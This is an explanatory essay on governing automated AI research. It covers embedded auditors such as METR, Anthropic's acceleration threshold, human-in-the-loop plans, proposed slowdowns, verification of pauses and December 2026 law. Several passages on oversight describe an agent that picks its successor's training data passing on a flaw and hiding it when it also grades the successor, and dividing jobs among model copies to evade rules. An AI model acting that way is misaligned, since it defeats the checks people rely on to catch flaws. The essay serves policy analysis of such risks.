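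Governments could also require independent experts to test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or place auditors inside the company. American regulators already station inspectors at nuclear power plants and examiners at banks. Anthropic has voluntarily accepted embedded evaluators (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR employees now have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

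Unlike a bank examiner, who has legal authority, METR depends on an invitation. Anthropic had already removed from the November assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full version. That would let officials check the reasoning without showing it to competitors, though every extra copy of a valuable research method increases the risk of theft.

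Voluntary disclosure still has value. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's periodic risk reports revealed a lot that the company didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming, and that this overcame his initial scepticism. Speed may be a harder problem than secrecy. METR's assessment took eleven weeks. If research moved ten times as fast as before, a company would make progress in that time that used to take more than two years.

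### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Audits make little difference unless someone acts on the results. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic tries to settle in advance what it will do once AI can automate its research or has greatly accelerated it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet this threshold, one of which is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model in November, doesn't seem close to this.

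The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which has two main conditions:

1. **The pace doubles.** Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.
2. **AI is a plausible cause.** Automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, which extra staff or compute can't explain by themselves.

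Zinner adds that the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Within about three months, Anthropic and outside experts gave several different answers about whether the company had met this test.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Leading indicators show a speed-up of less than two |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
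| 5 November | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

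Anthropic's last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's general direction. Counting expected progress makes sense because the evidence arrives late. If the speed-up doubled every six months and Anthropic's measurements were three months out of date, the actual speed-up would be about 2.8-fold by the time they showed a twofold one.

But outsiders can't check an expectation the way METR checked past data. Zinner points out that the filing names no future models, gives no dates and doesn't quantify the acceleration. He also found no separate announcement of the decision. Companies can face lawsuits if they leave a serious risk out of a prospectus, so Anthropic may have made the disclosure partly for its investors.

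Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which describes an earlier version of the policy, explains that the company commits to pursue certain safety goals whatever its competitors do. One goal, called "eyes on everything", is to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats from staff or AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of alignment. These measures could expose a plot or a misbehaving agent, but they also make people depend on AI to report what other AI systems are doing.

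Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's development acknowledges that many people had read earlier versions as a promise to pause unilaterally, and takes significant responsibility for the move away from that approach. The policy now describes more accurately what a company under competitive pressure will do, but it restrains the company less.

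A rule based on pace also ignores how a company uses AI. A company could double its pace with people approving every important step or with no one checking the work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson addresses this problem by asking how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

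People can easily test and undo the work of an agent that speeds up code in a sealed environment. But an agent that chooses its successor's training data could pass on a flaw, and if it also grades the successor, it could hide the flaw. Rules about combining such jobs could apply before the pace of research changed. They would have to cover the whole process, because a company might otherwise get around them by dividing the jobs among several copies of one model.

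### Keeping people in the loop on purpose

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jakub Pachocki also want people and AI to work in tandem. Pachocki describes their first priority as building the automated researcher, working with it on alignment and finding ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop. He sees the main challenge as automating research in a way that keeps people involved.

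A company can build a system that does research without people and still choose to involve them, so the two goals are compatible. But only the goal of automating research has a deadline and a test, which is whether an agent completes research by itself. Pachocki doesn't say how to tell whether people remain a real part of the process. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people at OpenAI still step in often, but they do so because agents need help, and agents will need less of it as they improve.

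OpenAI could test human oversight by planting faults in proposed training runs and publishing how often its staff caught them. It could also guarantee reviewers a minimum time for each decision and reserve some research for people, so that they keep the skills to judge the research AI does. Without measures like these, staff could end up approving whatever the AI proposes.

A real human role also limits speed, because by Amdahl's law the steps that aren't accelerated cap the overall speedup. The tandem plan therefore slows down a company that could otherwise go faster, and a rival that dropped the human step could overtake it.

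### Calls to slow down

Pachocki accepts that keeping people involved may not be enough. He expects and hopes that "voluntary slowdowns" will become common, because no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary. Voluntary restraint would last until developers shared a set of safety standards. He wants those standards to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

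Other leaders have made similar appeals. In June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani report. Clark describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of the major Western laboratories, including Amodei and chief scientists from several companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a debate inside OpenAI about how far and how fast the race could safely go.

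These appeals are hard to reconcile with the companies' plans. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's share prospectus presents recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and says the company will lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus also makes clear that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Scientific American notes that Anthropic's June call for the option of a pause came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares, and that some sceptics see such warnings as a business strategy.

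A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Outsiders can't tell whether it is sincere or just promoting itself until someone offers it a joint slowdown that it can verify.

Anthropic says it would expect to accept such an offer if the other leading developers did too. It sets demanding conditions:

- Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, must agree to stop under the same conditions.
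- Each must be able to verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement must say what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Governments could also limit the pace of AI development without stopping it entirely. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to have adequate safety measures before they continue, or limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. Officials could work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs while the rest of the site keeps running. Chan and colleagues point to *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for verification, international agreements and deterrence.

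### The incentive to cheat

An article from the Council on Foreign Relations calls Anthropic's proposal an "extremely complex process of AI arms control". A developer that secretly continued while everyone else paused could take the lead. Let G be the value of that lead, P the penalty if inspectors catch the developer, and q the chance that they do. Cheating pays if

(1 − q) × G > q × P

To deter cheating, inspectors need a chance of detection above G/(G + P), where G is the value of the lead a cheat would gain and P is the size of the penalty. If G equals P, the chance must exceed 50%. If G is 19 times P, it must exceed 95%. A fast takeoff makes deterrence harder because it makes a short lead more valuable and may leave the cheat too powerful for anyone to punish.

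Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that their inputs have many ordinary uses. Satellites can find a large data centre, and its cooling units can indicate its capacity, but neither shows whether the chips are answering customers' questions or running thousands of automated researchers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several kinds of check, so that if one failed, another might still work. Chips could have built-in security features, separate devices could monitor them, and whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations. Many of the necessary devices don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Whistleblowing would also become less effective if AI did most of the research, because fewer people would know about a violation.

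An agreement that banned only large training runs would still let companies improve their algorithms through small experiments. If efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, as it has recently, algorithms would become about six times as efficient during a year-long pause. The first large run afterwards could bring a sudden jump in capabilities. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor ordinary research as well, which is harder to see and more valuable to spies.

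Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, but says that such verification systems took decades to build. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987, and it ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. Only a few companies can afford to develop frontier AI models, so an agreement could begin with a small number of parties, which is an advantage over many arms-control problems. It would need more parties as costs fell.

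### The case against slowing down

A slowdown that binds only careful developers could let reckless ones catch up. Anthropic says a unilateral pause would mostly change who was in front. One person quoted in Scientific American said that, leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down." The risk of being overtaken is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against a short pause, because a developer with a six-month lead could spend three months on safety and still be ahead.

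Slower progress would also delay benefits. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people need them for defence, including securing critical computer systems while there is still time. Delaying medical advances could also lead to more deaths. If new treatments would save 100,000 people a year, a six-month pause would lead to 50,000 deaths. The pause would still save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by more than 1 in 160,000.

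Supporters of a pause think it could easily reduce the risk by that much. Opponents can reply that nobody knows whether it would reduce the risk at all, and that a pause might increase it by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The estimate therefore depends mostly on who would stop and what researchers would do with the time. The case for a pause would be stronger if alignment researchers could use the idle chips.

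Governments could abuse the power to pause AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Published criteria, a fixed end date and a right of appeal to independent courts would make such abuse harder. Even so, an agency that could inspect every large data centre and stop its work would hold a great deal of power, which a future leader might want to use for other purposes.

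Governments could avoid some of these problems by speeding up safety work instead. Chan and colleagues mention tax incentives, prizes and compute grants for alignment research and for useful applications such as treatments for neglected diseases. One country can do this without an international agreement or foreign inspectors. But safety research may not keep up if companies accelerate capability research just as much.

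### What the law covers in December 2026

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Laws have been particularly slow to cover models that companies use only internally.

| Rules | Main duties | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents | Covered in part: developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
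| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Providers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks | Unclear: the Act focuses on models that reach the market and exempts much research and testing before release |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI services | Providers of public services meet rules on content, data and security | Exempt if the company offers no service to the public in mainland China |

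California's law comes closest to covering automated research, but a company could describe its internal risks under that law without reporting how much of its research AI does or how fast progress has become. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

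Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It is less clear whether it can use this power on a model that only does research. The Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exclusion covers its automated researcher. A regulator could reply that the researcher is essential because it builds the model that customers use.

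Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses before they need them. For example, a legislature could require reports now and give regulators stronger powers only after a developer's pace doubles. It would also have to decide who measures the pace, since Anthropic, METR and Cotra gave different answers within a week in November.
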